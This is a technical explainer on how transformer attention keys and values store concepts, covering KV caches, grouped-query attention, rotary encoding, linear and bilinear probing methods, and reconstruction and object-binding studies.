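# Where concepts are represented in transformer attention: keys, values and their interaction

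## How attention stores and reads information

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, in a language model, predicts the next one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use some version of it. Its characteristic operation is attention, which moves information from other tokens into a token's representation. For every token so far, each attention layer holds two kinds of vector: keys, which determine how much later tokens draw on that token, and values, which contain the information they receive.

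Suppose a model is given the sentence "Alice owns the red box" and is then asked about the box. The question's tokens can get information from the earlier sentence only through its keys and values. We can't tell from the design alone whether the fact about Alice is stored in the keys, in the values, or only in their interaction. Anyone who wants to read or change a model's internal states needs to know which.

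### One token through one head

The network represents each token as a vector x, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Every layer reads x through a linear map and adds its result back, so at any depth x is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers have added. In the original transformer, x had 512 dimensions; in large models it can have tens of thousands. A layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately.

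The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head has its own learned matrices, three of which turn x into a query, a key and a value (most current models first rescale x, a step that the equations here leave out):

q = W_Q x,  k = W_K x,  v = W_V x

To update the token at position t, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key at every position i up to t, and divides by the square root of d_head, the number of entries in a query or key:

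s_i = (q_t · k_i) / √d_head

A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

a_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Finally the head averages the values with these weights, applies its fourth matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream of token t:

output_t = W_O Σ_i a_i v_i

Dividing by √d_head keeps the scores from growing too large. If the entries of q and k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_head. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push the softmax into a region where training gradients almost vanish. In a language model, the head also sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity. This gives those positions zero weight, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

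Suppose a head has two dimensions, the query is (2, 0), and two stored tokens have keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and values v1 and v2. The dot products of the query with the keys are 2 and 0, and dividing them by √2 gives scores of about 1.41 and 0. Their exponentials are about 4.11 and 1, so the weights are 4.11/5.11 ≈ 0.80 and 1/5.11 ≈ 0.20. The head passes 0.80 v1 + 0.20 v2 to W_O.

The weights do not depend on the values v1 and v2, and they depend on only part of what the keys contain. If the first key were (1, 5), its score would be the same, because the query's second component is zero. With the query (0, 2), that 5 would produce a dot product of 10. A key can thus contain information that affects its score for one query but not for another. The softmax also depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same vector to both keys shifts both scores by the same amount and leaves the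 weights at 0.80 and 0.20.

### What the cache keeps

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it compares the new token's query with the keys of all the tokens before it. Because a token cannot attend to later tokens, its key and value do not change when new tokens arrive. Implementations therefore compute each key and value once and store them in the KV cache. *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2026) describes the step as scoring the current query against all stored keys and reusing the stored values.

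A token's query has no further use once the layer has processed the token, and the cache stores neither the query nor x. Later tokens can access a past token only through its keys and values in each layer. The model computes these before the later tokens exist, so the key for "box" is the same whether the next sentence is a question about the box's owner or its colour.

The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. The size in bytes of the keys, and likewise of the values, is the number of tokens times the number of layers, key-value heads, dimensions per head and bytes per number. For a model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads of 128 dimensions and two bytes per number, keys and values together take up about 131 kilobytes per token, or some 13 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens. This memory use is the reason for some of the design changes described below.

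### The two circuits of a head

If we put the definitions of q, k and v back into the equations, the four matrices appear only in pairs:

s_i = x_t^T (W_Q^T W_K) x_i / √d_head

output_t = Σ_i a_i (W_O W_V) x_i

Elhage and colleagues based their analysis on this regrouping. The product W_Q^T W_K is the query-key circuit, which determines where the head reads. The product W_O W_V is the value-output circuit (they write "OV"), which determines what the head writes once it reads there. To show that the two can be studied separately, they propose a thought experiment that runs the model twice, first recording all the attention weights and then holding them fixed at those values. In the second run, the model's output scores for the next token are a linear function of the input tokens. This linearity applies to the small models they examined, which had at most two layers and no feed-forward parts,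 but the split inside a single head follows from algebra and holds at any model size.

The split also limits what one head can do, and Elhage and colleagues found this limit in trained one-layer models. A head that helps predict both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" attends from "in" and from "at" back to "keep", and its value-output circuit then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". Because what it writes depends only on "keep", it also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues call such cases bugs, though probably ones worth having on balance.

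Keys and values are both projections of the same x, and nothing in the equations prevents W_K from passing on the same information as W_V, so we cannot conclude from the algebra that keys are addresses and values are contents.

The coordinates of a key have no fixed meaning, which matters to anyone who inspects stored vectors directly. A key affects the model only through its scores with queries. If M is any invertible matrix, replacing W_K with M W_K and W_Q with (M⁻¹)ᵀ W_Q changes the keys in the cache but leaves every score, and hence the model's behaviour, the same. Values can be transformed in the same way if W_O is changed to compensate.

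In the first layer, a key reflects its own token and perhaps its position, but from the second layer on, x also includes what earlier heads wrote, which may have come from other tokens. Elhage and colleagues call it composition when one head's output feeds the queries, keys or values of a later head. So the key at "box" in a middle layer may well carry information about Alice.

### Shared heads and rotated keys

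The original 2017 transformer gives each query head its own key head and value head. Most current models instead use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values (*HydraHead*, 2026). Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues proposed it in *GQA* (2023) as a compromise between the original design, which has as many groups as query heads, and the older multi-query attention, which has a single group. They converted an existing model, T5 XXL, by averaging the key and value matrices within each group and then training it for a further 5% of the original number of steps.

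| Version of T5 XXL | Key-value heads | Seconds per sample | Average score on seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original multi-head | one per query head | 1.51 | 47.2 |
| Grouped-query | 8 | 0.28 | 47.1 |
| Multi-query | 1 | 0.24 | 46.6 |

Grouped-query attention with eight groups nearly matched the quality of multi-head attention and ran more than five times as fast. Ainslie and colleagues tested only models with a separate encoder and decoder, but they expected grouped-query attention to have a stronger advantage over multi-query attention in decoder-only models, which have since become standard.

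When heads share keys, a layer's keys have less room for information about the residual vector x. In the original transformer, with 512 dimensions and 8 heads of 64, the keys of one layer together have 512 entries, as many as x, and if the stacked key matrices are invertible, one can compute x exactly from the keys. If the heads shared keys in two groups, the same layer would store 128 key entries per token. A linear map from 512 dimensions to 128 sends at least 384 independent directions to zero, so whatever x holds only along those directions is missing from that layer's keys, though it may survive in the values or in another layer. How much this loses in practice depends on how far real residual vectors spread over all their dimensions, which we can't determine by counting dimensions.

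Sharing also means that each key serves all the query heads in its group and each value feeds the same number of output maps, as the equations in *TransMLA* (2025) show. One query head may ignore part of a key that another head in the group uses, so a finding about what one head reads from a key does not establish what the whole model reads from it.

The other departure concerns position. Without some extra device attention has no notion of word order: if we shuffle the input tokens of an unmasked layer, the outputs come out shuffled in the same way and otherwise unchanged. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which supplies the order by rotating queries and keys. It splits each of these vectors into pairs of coordinates and turns each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Write R(φ) for a rotation by the angle φ, and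 let the query stand at position m and the key at position n. For one pair of coordinates the dot product becomes

(R(mθ) q) · (R(nθ) k) = q^T R((n − m)θ) k

The two absolute positions cancel, so the score depends only on the distance between them. Li (2026) derives this result in *Position Encoding in Transformers* and notes that a single rotated key still depends on its absolute position.

The pairs turn at very different speeds. In a head of eight dimensions with the usual settings, the four pairs turn by 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per token. Over 100 tokens, the fastest pair makes almost sixteen full turns and the slowest turns less than six degrees.

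Implementations usually cache keys after the rotation, according to Li, and usually leave values unrotated. If the same content appears at two positions, its cached keys therefore differ even where its values agree. The rotation preserves the vector's length and can be reversed if the position is known, so no information is lost. But rotated keys are harder for a fixed linear reader to interpret, because the direction that represents "fruit" in a fast-rotating pair of coordinates changes within a few tokens. A comparison between cached keys and values may therefore underestimate the information in the keys, unless the researcher undoes the rotation or records the keys before it. RoPE also removes most of the freedom to re-mix key coordinates described above, because the matrix M must now commute with all the rotations. This leaves only rotation and rescaling within each pair.

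### Another use of "key" and "value"

The feed-forward parts of a transformer also go by the name of "key-value memories", after work by Geva and colleagues. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, write the operation as

FF(x) = φ(x W_K + b_K) W_V + b_V

where x is a row vector and φ is a simple non-linear function that acts on each entry separately. Each column of W_K works like a key: its match with x determines how strongly the corresponding row of W_V, the value, enters the output. The resemblance to attention is real, but these keys and values are weights. Training fixes them, they are the same for every prompt, and they contain nothing about the particular text in front of the model. The keys and values of attention are activations, which the model computes afresh from each text. A result about feed-forward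 memories, which typically concerns facts learned in training, therefore does not carry over to the cache. The reuse of the symbols W_K and W_V for different matrices makes the confusion easy.

### Concepts, features and probes

In interpretability research, a concept is a property of the input that people can name and label, such as a category ("fruit"), an attribute ("red") or a relation ("Alice owns the box"). A feature is a direction, or a small subspace, in the model's vectors that tracks some property. For example, a fixed vector f is a feature for "fruit" if its dot product with a token's key is high for fruits and low for everything else. A concept may also correspond to several features or to none.

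Models appear to store more features than their vectors have dimensions, which is called superposition. For example, three unit vectors in a plane can point 120 degrees apart, but each has a dot product of −0.5 with the other two, so reading one feature also picks up interference from the others. Elhage and colleagues expected heavy superposition in the residual stream because the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

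Researchers usually look for a concept with a linear probe. They freeze the model, collect its internal vectors for many labelled inputs, and train a linear classifier to predict the label from the vector. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained more than 144,000 probes on vision and language models. They found that accuracy depends on both the layer and the component within it, and that the best choice of each depends on the other. For attention, they probed the module's output as a whole, without separating the keys from the values.

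## What it means for a concept to be in the keys or the values

Saying that keys or values "encode" a concept can mean that the vectors contain enough information to determine it, that some decoder, such as a probe, can extract it, or that the model's behaviour depends on it. If a probe predicts from a token's key whether the token names a fruit with 95% accuracy, that is evidence that the keys encode "fruit" in the second sense, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the information. If the probe had failed, the keys might still have contained the information in a form the probe could not read. A claim about encoding must also specify which vectors it concerns, since one head's key at one token contains much less information than all the keys of a layer.

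### Present, decodable, used

We start with a collection of inputs, such as all sentences like "Alice owns the red box" with different names and colours. A concept C has a label for each input, such as the owner's name. We write z for the key, the value or the set of such vectors we are studying.

C is *present* in z if z determines the label, meaning that some function g, however complicated, satisfies g(z) = C on every input. Two inputs with different labels must therefore have different z.

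The concept C is *decodable* from z if a probe from a stated class, such as linear classifiers, predicts C's label on new inputs better than a stated control does. A common control is the same kind of probe trained on randomly reassigned labels. "Decodable" is well defined only when both the class and the control are specified.

C is *used* in z if changing z to what it would be under a different label changes the model's output in the predicted way. For example, suppose we replace the keys of the "Alice" sentence with those of the same sentence about Bob. If the model then names Bob as the owner, it uses the owner's identity in those keys. The change in output must match the prediction because damaging a vector can also change the output.

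A concept can be present in a key without being linearly decodable. Suppose a key has two coordinates. The first is +1 for Alice and −1 for Bob, and the second is +1 for red and −1 for blue. The concept is whether the sentence pairs Alice with red or Bob with blue. The key determines the answer, which is "yes" when the coordinates have the same sign. But the two "yes" keys, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), average to (0, 0), and so do the two "no" keys. A linear regression therefore does no better than guessing the mean. The best linear classifier gets only three of the four cases right, while multiplying the coordinates gives the right answer in all four.

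A concept can also be decodable without being used. Suppose a head's queries always have zero as their second component, and its keys are (1, 5) for fruits and (1, −5) for everything else. A linear probe can separate the two groups without error. But each query gives every key the same score, so swapping a fruit's key for a non-fruit's key doesn't change the head's output. Values can also contain unused information, if W_O maps the relevant direction to zero or if later tokens barely attend to the token.

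A model can also use a concept that we fail to decode from its keys. In the Alice-red example, suppose two heads have the queries (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the text contains one token of each of the four kinds. Without the division by √d_head, the two heads' attention weights add up to 0.79 for each "yes" token and 0.21 for each "no" token. If both heads write the same thing, the model uses a concept that a linear regression on the keys could not decode.

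An intervention can make a model appear to use a concept in a way it normally doesn't. For example, adding a large "fruit" vector to a key may change the output even if the model's own keys never vary in that direction. Replacing the key or value with one that the model produced on another input avoids this problem. If the replacement has the predicted effect, the key or value must carry some information about the label.

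### What the two projections pass on

Suppose that a concept corresponds to a direction c in the residual stream, so that turning it on adds a multiple t of c to x. The key and value then become

k = W_K (x + t c) = W_K x + t W_K c

v = W_V (x + t c) = W_V x + t W_V c

A concept with direction c affects the keys if W_K c is nonzero, and the values if W_V c is nonzero. For example, a head that reads a four-dimensional residual stream x might have the key k = (x₁, x₂) and the value v = (x₂, x₃).

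| Direction c | W_K c | W_V c | Visible to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | keys only |
| Dimension 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | keys and values |
| Dimension 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | values only |
| Dimension 4 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | neither |

A token with x = (3, 1, 2, 7) has the key (3, 1) and the value (1, 2). Changing the 7 would not affect what later tokens receive from this token through this head, although the token's own query might still depend on dimension 4.

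Concepts need not line up with single dimensions. The direction (1, 0, 1, 0) changes the key by (1, 0) through dimension 1 and the value by (0, 1) through dimension 3. Some concepts, such as whether x₁ and x₃ have the same sign, can be determined only from the key and value together.

Visibility depends only on the weights, but presence also depends on the inputs. If the head's key were (x₁ + x₄, x₂), dimensions 1 and 4 would both be visible, but a first entry of 10 could come from 3 + 7 or 7 + 3, so the key would not determine x₁ or x₄. If every token with a high x₄ also has a high x₁, the original key contains information about x₄ even though dimension 4 is invisible to it.

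In a large model, almost any concept direction would be visible to some degree in both the keys and the values. For a head with 128 dimensions in a model with 4,096, W_K and W_V each send at least 3,968 independent directions to zero, but a random direction almost never lies entirely in the space they span. If W_K simply projected x onto 128 perpendicular directions, a random direction of length 1 would keep on average 1/32 of its squared length, which corresponds to about 18% of its length.

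Some models also normalise each head's keys before caching them, which makes the keys a nonlinear function of the input. *WUSH-KV* (2026), a method for storing the cache at lower precision, takes this step into account. If the normalisation gives all keys the same length, a concept that only makes the key longer has no effect on the cached key.

### When the keys determine the values

Now stack the matrices of all the heads in a layer, so that k and v stand for all the layer's keys and values at one token. When every query head has its own key head, the stacked W_K is usually square, and if it is also invertible, the keys determine x, as noted earlier. They then determine the values too:

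v = W_V x = (W_V W_K⁻¹) k

*Slim attention* (Graef and Wasielewski, 2025) uses this identity to store only the keys and compute the values from them when needed, which halves the cache without changing the model's output. For example, if k = (x₁ + x₂, x₂) and v = (x₁, x₁ + x₂), then v = (k₁ − k₂, k₁), so a token with the key (5, 3) must have the value (2, 5).

If W_K is invertible, any concept present in the values is also present in the keys, and if W_V is invertible too, the keys and values contain the same concepts. This follows from the matrices, without any experiment on the model's behaviour. It is the main reason that testing for presence so rarely settles whether a concept is in the keys or the values.

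The identity applies to all the heads of a layer together. A single head's key matrix is not square, so recovering that head's value generally requires the keys of all the other heads too. A concept in a head's value may therefore be missing from the same head's key. With rotary encoding, one must also undo the rotation before applying the identity.

Graef and Wasielewski consider it extremely unlikely that a large square matrix has a determinant of exactly zero. They also checked the identity on every layer of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model. They converted the weights to double precision, computed W_V W_K⁻¹, and confirmed that multiplying it by W_K gave back W_V to within numerical tolerance. But an invertible matrix can still shrink some directions far more than others. If it shrinks one direction by a factor of 10,000, recovering x multiplies rounding errors along that direction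 by 10,000, so information that is present in exact arithmetic may be unreadable from keys stored at low precision.

The identity does not hold under grouped-query attention, because W_K then has fewer rows than columns. *AQUA* (2025), which proposes a more efficient attention method, gives the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B as 4,096 for x and 128 for each of 8 key-value heads, or 1,024 key dimensions per layer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes the model family, lists the same model dimension and number of key-value heads for the 8B model, and 8 key-value heads for the two larger models as well. If the head dimension is the model dimension divided by the number of query heads, it is 128 in all three models.

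| Model size | Dimensions of x | Key dimensions per layer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 4,096 | 1,024 | 1/4 |
| 70B | 8,192 | 1,024 | 1/8 |
| 405B | 16,384 | 1,024 | 1/16 |

In the 8B model, at least 3,072 independent directions of x have no effect on any key in a given layer. Two residual vectors that differ along such a direction have identical keys but may have different values, so no function can compute the values from the keys for every possible x. The keys and values each have 1,024 dimensions, so at least 2,048 independent directions affect neither in that layer.

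Gemma2-9B is an intermediate case. According to Graef and Wasielewski, each layer has 2,048 key dimensions and 2,048 value dimensions, while x has 3,584. Neither the keys nor the values alone have enough entries to determine every x. Together they have 4,096, which is enough to determine x if the stacked W_K and W_V have full rank. In that case, some information about x is present only in the combination of keys and values.

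When W_K is not invertible, we can still use the weights alone to estimate the value from the key. *LowRAM* (Delgado, Hazard and colleagues, 2026) replaces the inverse with the pseudoinverse, which recovers the part of x that the keys depend on and sets the rest to zero. In the four-dimensional example, this estimates the value as (x₂, 0) when it is really (x₂, x₃), because x₃ affects only the value. *LowRAM* uses the estimate only as the starting point for a trained predictor, which can do better than the weights alone because the dimensions of real residual vectors do not vary independently.

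The dimension counts above are for a single layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and its cache holds 65,536 numbers for each token, sixteen times as many as x has. Information missing from one layer's keys may therefore be available in another layer.

### Keys without fixed coordinates

If visibility is a matter of degree, one might hope to measure how strongly a concept is in the keys by the length of W_K c, or by how far apart the keys of fruits and non-fruits lie. Neither works, because of the freedom to re-mix key coordinates described earlier. An invertible matrix M applied to the keys cancels out of every score if the queries undo it:

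((M⁻¹)ᵀ q) · (M k) = qᵀ M⁻¹ M k = q · k

The keys A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 2) have dot products of 0, 3 and 10 with the query (3, 5). If we multiply the first coordinate of every key by 10 and the second by 0.1, and divide the query's coordinates by the same factors, the keys become (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 0.2) and the query becomes (0.3, 50). The dot products do not change, but the distance from A to B grows from 1 to 10 and the distance from A to C shrinks from 2 to 0.2, so the nearest key to A is now C instead of B.

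The model behaves identically in both versions, so a tight cluster of fruit keys, or a coordinate that is unusually large for fruits, may reflect the basis that training happened to produce. A concept's presence and linear decodability don't depend on the basis, because M is invertible and a linear reader can undo it just as the queries do. However, a probe trained with a penalty on large weights may perform differently in the two versions. We can also measure a concept's effect on the scores, t q · (W_K c) / √d_head for the queries that the model produces, which is the same in every basis.

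Some designs use this freedom. In *Grouped Value Attention*, Tripathi, Kumar and Khan (2026) train models that compute the content part of each key by multiplying the cached value by a fixed matrix. At inference, the model can apply the matrix to the query instead and score the cached values directly, with exactly the same results. The cache then holds one content vector per token in each group of heads, which serves as both key and value. In *W_K, W_V is probably all you need*, Karbevski and Mijoski prove that, under mild assumptions, the identity matrix can replace W_Q. With adjusted attention scaling and weight decay, small GPT-style models that they trained this way from scratch matched the baseline.

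With rotary encoding, as explained above, M can only rotate and rescale within each pair of coordinates. Tripathi and colleagues need a more general matrix, so they apply the rotation only to a small separate part of the key. But even in a standard rotary model, M can multiply one pair by 10 and another by 0.1, so distances between keys are still arbitrary.

### Recovering the input from the cache

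If someone can recover the input text from the cache, then the cache contains every concept that the text determines, including "Alice owns the red box". *Shadow in the Cache* (2025), which studies this kind of recovery as a privacy risk, observes that cache entries correspond directly to the input tokens, whereas deep hidden states fuse information.

This is consistent with the dimension counts above. In the first layer, an unrotated key depends only on its own token, and a vocabulary has perhaps 100,000 tokens. In 1,024 dimensions, W_K would map two tokens' vectors to the same key only by coincidence. A key's 1,024 numbers are too few to recover an arbitrary residual vector, but they are usually enough to identify which of the possible first-layer vectors produced the key. The first-layer keys at "Alice", "owns", "red" and "box" then jointly determine the fact about Alice, although no single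 key contains it.

In *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary*, Zhou, Wu and Jiang (2026) measured how well images can be reconstructed from the internal vectors of Gemma4, a model that turns image patches into tokens almost directly, without a separate vision encoder. They trained decoders to reconstruct the images and compared the edges in each reconstruction with those in the original, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match.

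| Layer | Cached keys and values | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4202 | 0.3141 |
| 6 | 0.1656 | 0.2319 |
| 12 | 0.1530 | 0.0962 |

Shuffling the positions of the layer-0 vectors as a control reduced the correlations to 0.0045 for the cache and 0.0027 for the residual stream. The early cache therefore contains much of the image's structure. Because the decoder read keys and values together, the scores do not measure how much each contributes.

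In layers 0 and 12, reconstructions from the cache scored higher than those from the residual stream. The model computes keys and values from the residual stream, so if both measurements come from the same point in the layer, the cache cannot contain more information about the image. In that case, the information must have been easier to decode from the cache. A successful reconstruction shows that the information is present, but it can also be present when the reconstruction is poor. The decline in scores with depth may therefore be partly due to a change in format.

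In a follow-up, *Pixel Decodability Is Not a Compression Signal*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared how decodable image regions were with how much models used them. They divided images into 16 regions and asked two models questions about text in the images. For each region, they measured how well a decoder could reconstruct it from the cached keys and values, relative to a shuffled control. They also blocked attention to the region's keys and values and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell. On 72 held-out images, after adjusting for attention, texture and position, the correlation between the two measures was −0.009 for Gemma-4-12B and −0.052 for InternVL3.5-8B, which has a vision encoder. Both confidence intervals included zero, with upper limits of 0.057 and 0.010.

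The attention that a region received weakly predicted its use, with correlations of 0.113 and 0.120, so the measure of use was not pure noise. Attention accounted for only about one per cent of the variation in use. The models did use the image content in their caches, since blocking the whole image lowered the log-probability by 8.1 and 9.9 on average. Blocking one region may have little effect because other regions carry the same information.

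Tests that remove many tokens at once are less affected by this problem. When Zhou and colleagues removed half of an image's tokens from the cache, removing those with the most decodable content (again after adjustment) did less harm than removing tokens at random, with a difference in log-probability of 1.29 for Gemma and 1.13 for InternVL. They found no clear difference when they removed a quarter of the tokens.

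## Probing keys and values for concepts

We could test whether the keys or the values held the image content that Zhou and colleagues decoded from the cache by training the same kind of probe separately on each and comparing the probes' accuracy on new inputs. But a difference in accuracy can also come from the width of the inputs, the choice of layer or the rotation of the keys, so the comparison has to rule these out.

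### A fair comparison

Suppose the concept is "fruit" and each input sentence mentions one object, either a fruit or something else. We run the model on each sentence and, at the token that names the object, record each head's key (before and after RoPE) and value, along with the residual vector x from which the layer computes them. Using the same training sentences each time, we then train separate probes on the key k, the value v, their concatenation, and their outer product (every k_i v_j). The test sentences should name objects that don't appear in training, because otherwise a probe could score well by recognising individual fruits such as "apple" without detecting the general concept.

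Within a head, keys and values usually have the same width, 128 entries each in Llama 3.1 8B. A key joined to its value has 256 entries, so a probe on the pair may do better just because it has more weights than a probe on either one. One control is to join each key to a value from another sentence chosen at random. These mismatched pairs have the same width and kind of entries, so if the true pairs do better, the values must be adding information about their own tokens.

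The product needs the same control even more, because 128 times 128 products require 16,384 weights. A smaller bilinear probe computes (u · k)(w · v), where u and w are learned vectors, so it has 256 weights, as many as the joined probe. Adding several such terms makes it more flexible. Multiplying only matching entries (k_1 v_1, k_2 v_2 and so on) makes little sense here, because the coordinates of keys and values have no fixed relation to each other.

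The arbitrary coordinates of keys also matter for any probe with a penalty on large weights. Whitening removes this problem by transforming the keys so that, over the training data, their entries are uncorrelated and have variance one. If two versions of a model have keys that differ only by an invertible matrix, their whitened keys differ only by a rotation or reflection, which does not affect a penalty on squared weights.

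In models that use RoPE, the object's position in the test sentences affects how well a probe on keys works. If the object is always at the same position, its key always gets the same rotation, and a linear probe can do equally well before and after it. If the position varies, probing rotated keys is harder, as noted earlier. If fruits tend to come early in the sentence, a probe that seems to detect "fruit" may be detecting position. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (2026), which predicts one model's cache from another's, treats rotated keys, unrotated keys and values as three separate targets, and a concept probe could use the same division.

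*Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) describes a protocol for probing the residual stream that would carry over well to keys and values. Each prompt states which box holds each of 20 objects. At the token for each box's letter, a logistic regression predicts the box's place in the list, with chance accuracy of 5%. A second probe predicts which of 82 possible objects is in the box. The prompts assign objects to places at random, so neither label can be inferred from the other. Each run trains the probes on 1,000 prompts and tests them on another 1,000. Eight runs, each with new prompts, show how much the accuracy varies by chance.

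Picking the best result from a sweep over layers and heads also biases the reported score upward. Llama 3.1 8B has 256 key-value heads. If none of them held any information about the concept and each probe were tested on 400 balanced examples, the scores would scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and the best of 256 independent scores would typically be about 57%. Researchers should therefore choose the head on one set of sentences and report its score on another. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) adds that reporting only the best layer confuses where a model stores a concept with where a probe can best recover it. The best layer may be the one where the example sentences differ most in surface form.

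Probing one head at a time may also miss information present in the layer. *Decoding Probing* (2024) probed the attention patterns of GPT-2 XL for grammatical distinctions. Probes on most single heads had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) below 0.8, while probes on all heads together scored above 0.9. Some of that gain may come from the combined input having more dimensions, and a control with random labels would help detect this.

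For such a control, we give each word a fixed random label and train the same probe again. The test sentences must reuse the training words, because random labels for new words would be unpredictable. If each word had a single key of 128 entries, a linear classifier could in general fit any labelling of up to 129 words. With 100 words, it could learn the random labels as perfectly as the real ones. Another control randomises the vectors and keeps the labels. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two kinds of control are equivalent, and *What are They Thinking?* (2026) applied both to concept probes on seven language models.

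The residual vector serves as the reference. Since k = W_K x, a linear probe with weights w on an unrotated key is also a linear probe on x:

w · k = w · (W_K x) = (W_Kᵀ w) · x

Keys, values and the two joined together are linear functions of x, the residual vector after the rescaling that most models apply, provided the model does not normalise its keys. With unlimited data, no linear probe on them can therefore outperform the best linear probe on x. If a key probe does better in practice, the reason is that the key's 128 entries are easier to learn from than the 4,096 in x. The product kᵀ M v = xᵀ (W_Kᵀ M W_V) x is quadratic in x, so a probe on it should be compared with a quadratic probe on x.

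Probe accuracy can differ only slightly between places in a network. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) found a mean accuracy of 0.90 for probes on attention output in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.89 for probes on the residual stream. On data unlike the training data, these fell to 0.65 and 0.60. In smaller-scale experiments, *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) found extremely similar results whether it probed the residual stream or the updates that layers add to it. A one-point advantage for a key probe over a value probe in a single run is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between keys and values.

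### Joined or multiplied

"The combination of key and value" can mean the two vectors side by side or an interaction between them. Suppose a key contains only a sign a (+1 or −1) and its value contains only a sign b, where a and b are independent and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The table gives the accuracy of logistic regression probes for three concepts.

| Concept | Chance | Key | Value | Both joined | Product ab |
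|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sign a | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Which of the four pairs (a, b) | 25% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Whether ab = +1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

In the second row, the key narrows four possibilities to two and the value determines which is right, so concatenating the two vectors is enough. In the third row, knowing a tells us nothing about ab, because b is equally likely to agree or disagree with it. No probe on the key alone can do better than chance, however complex it is, and the same is true of the value. The concatenated vector determines the answer, but the regression cannot extract it, as in the earlier example with both signs in one key. A bilinear probe can extract it simply by multiplying a by b.

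A key k and value v can jointly encode a concept even when a linear probe on their concatenation fails. We can test for an interaction by appending a constant 1 to both k and v before multiplying them. The products then include every entry of k and v by itself, so the bilinear probe can do everything the linear probe can. If the bilinear probe does better on new data than the linear probe, and better than it does with mismatched key-value pairs, the improvement comes from the interaction.

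### Same-object probes in vision models

Researchers have mostly used bilinear probes to read a relation between two tokens, rather than between one token's key and its value. The best-studied case is in vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, asked whether the vectors x and y of two patches reveal that both belong to the same object. Their quadratic probe estimates the probability as

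σ(xᵀ W₁ᵀ W₂ y + b)

where σ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1, and W₁ and W₂ project each patch vector to a much smaller number of dimensions. They trained it on ADE20K, a collection of images with labelled objects, and compared it with several simpler probes. All the vectors came from the residual stream.

Most pairs of patches belong to different objects, so a probe that always predicts "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The quadratic probe did better than this baseline on every model, but by very different margins.

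| Model | Depth of best layer (0–1) | Best accuracy | Points above 72.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 0.78 | 90.2% | 17.6 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 0.77 | 88.8% | 16.2 |
| Supervised ViT-L | 0.39 | 84.2% | 11.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 0.65 | 82.9% | 10.3 |
| MAE ViT-L | 0.13 | 76.3% | 3.7 |

DINOv2 learns without labels by matching its outputs for different views of an image, CLIP learns to match images with captions, and MAE learns to fill in hidden patches. Since MAE has the same general architecture, the differences suggest that the signal depends on training.

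The quadratic probe also clearly outperformed a linear one, and Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the model represents the relation in quadratic form. But their linear probe scores a pair of patches by Wx + Wy + b, which adds one number for each patch. If the two objects in an image have the codes +1 and −1, pairs from the same object add up to 2 or −2 and mixed pairs to 0, so no single threshold separates them. The linear probe would therefore fail on almost any relation of sameness, however the model represented it. The quadratic probe also outperformed a probe that first assigns each patch an object identity and then compares the two identities. This result is more informative because that probe can detect matches too.

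Li and colleagues also looked for evidence that the model uses the information the probe reads. In two middle layers, the probe's scores correlated with attention weights at 0.163 and 0.201. When they shuffled the part of the patch vectors that the probe reads at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, a measure of how well the model separates individual objects fell from 35.14% to 28.19%. Replacing that part with its average over the true object raised the measure to 37.02%. The improvement is stronger evidence than the drop, because shuffling can do general damage, but they do not claim to have established a causal link between binding and performance.

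An accuracy of 90% may also depend heavily on patches that lie close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, trained similar probes and measured how often they classified two patches of the same object as belonging together, at different distances and for objects of similar size. For the largest objects in DINOv3, the probability fell from 0.74 for patches less than three apart to 0.50 for patches 22 to 32 apart. The probe also wrongly grouped patches from two different objects 12 to 13 points more often when the objects were of the same class. This gap was only about 5 or 6 points in a simple test of whether the patch vectors point in similar directions, so the trained probe uses more than this similarity.

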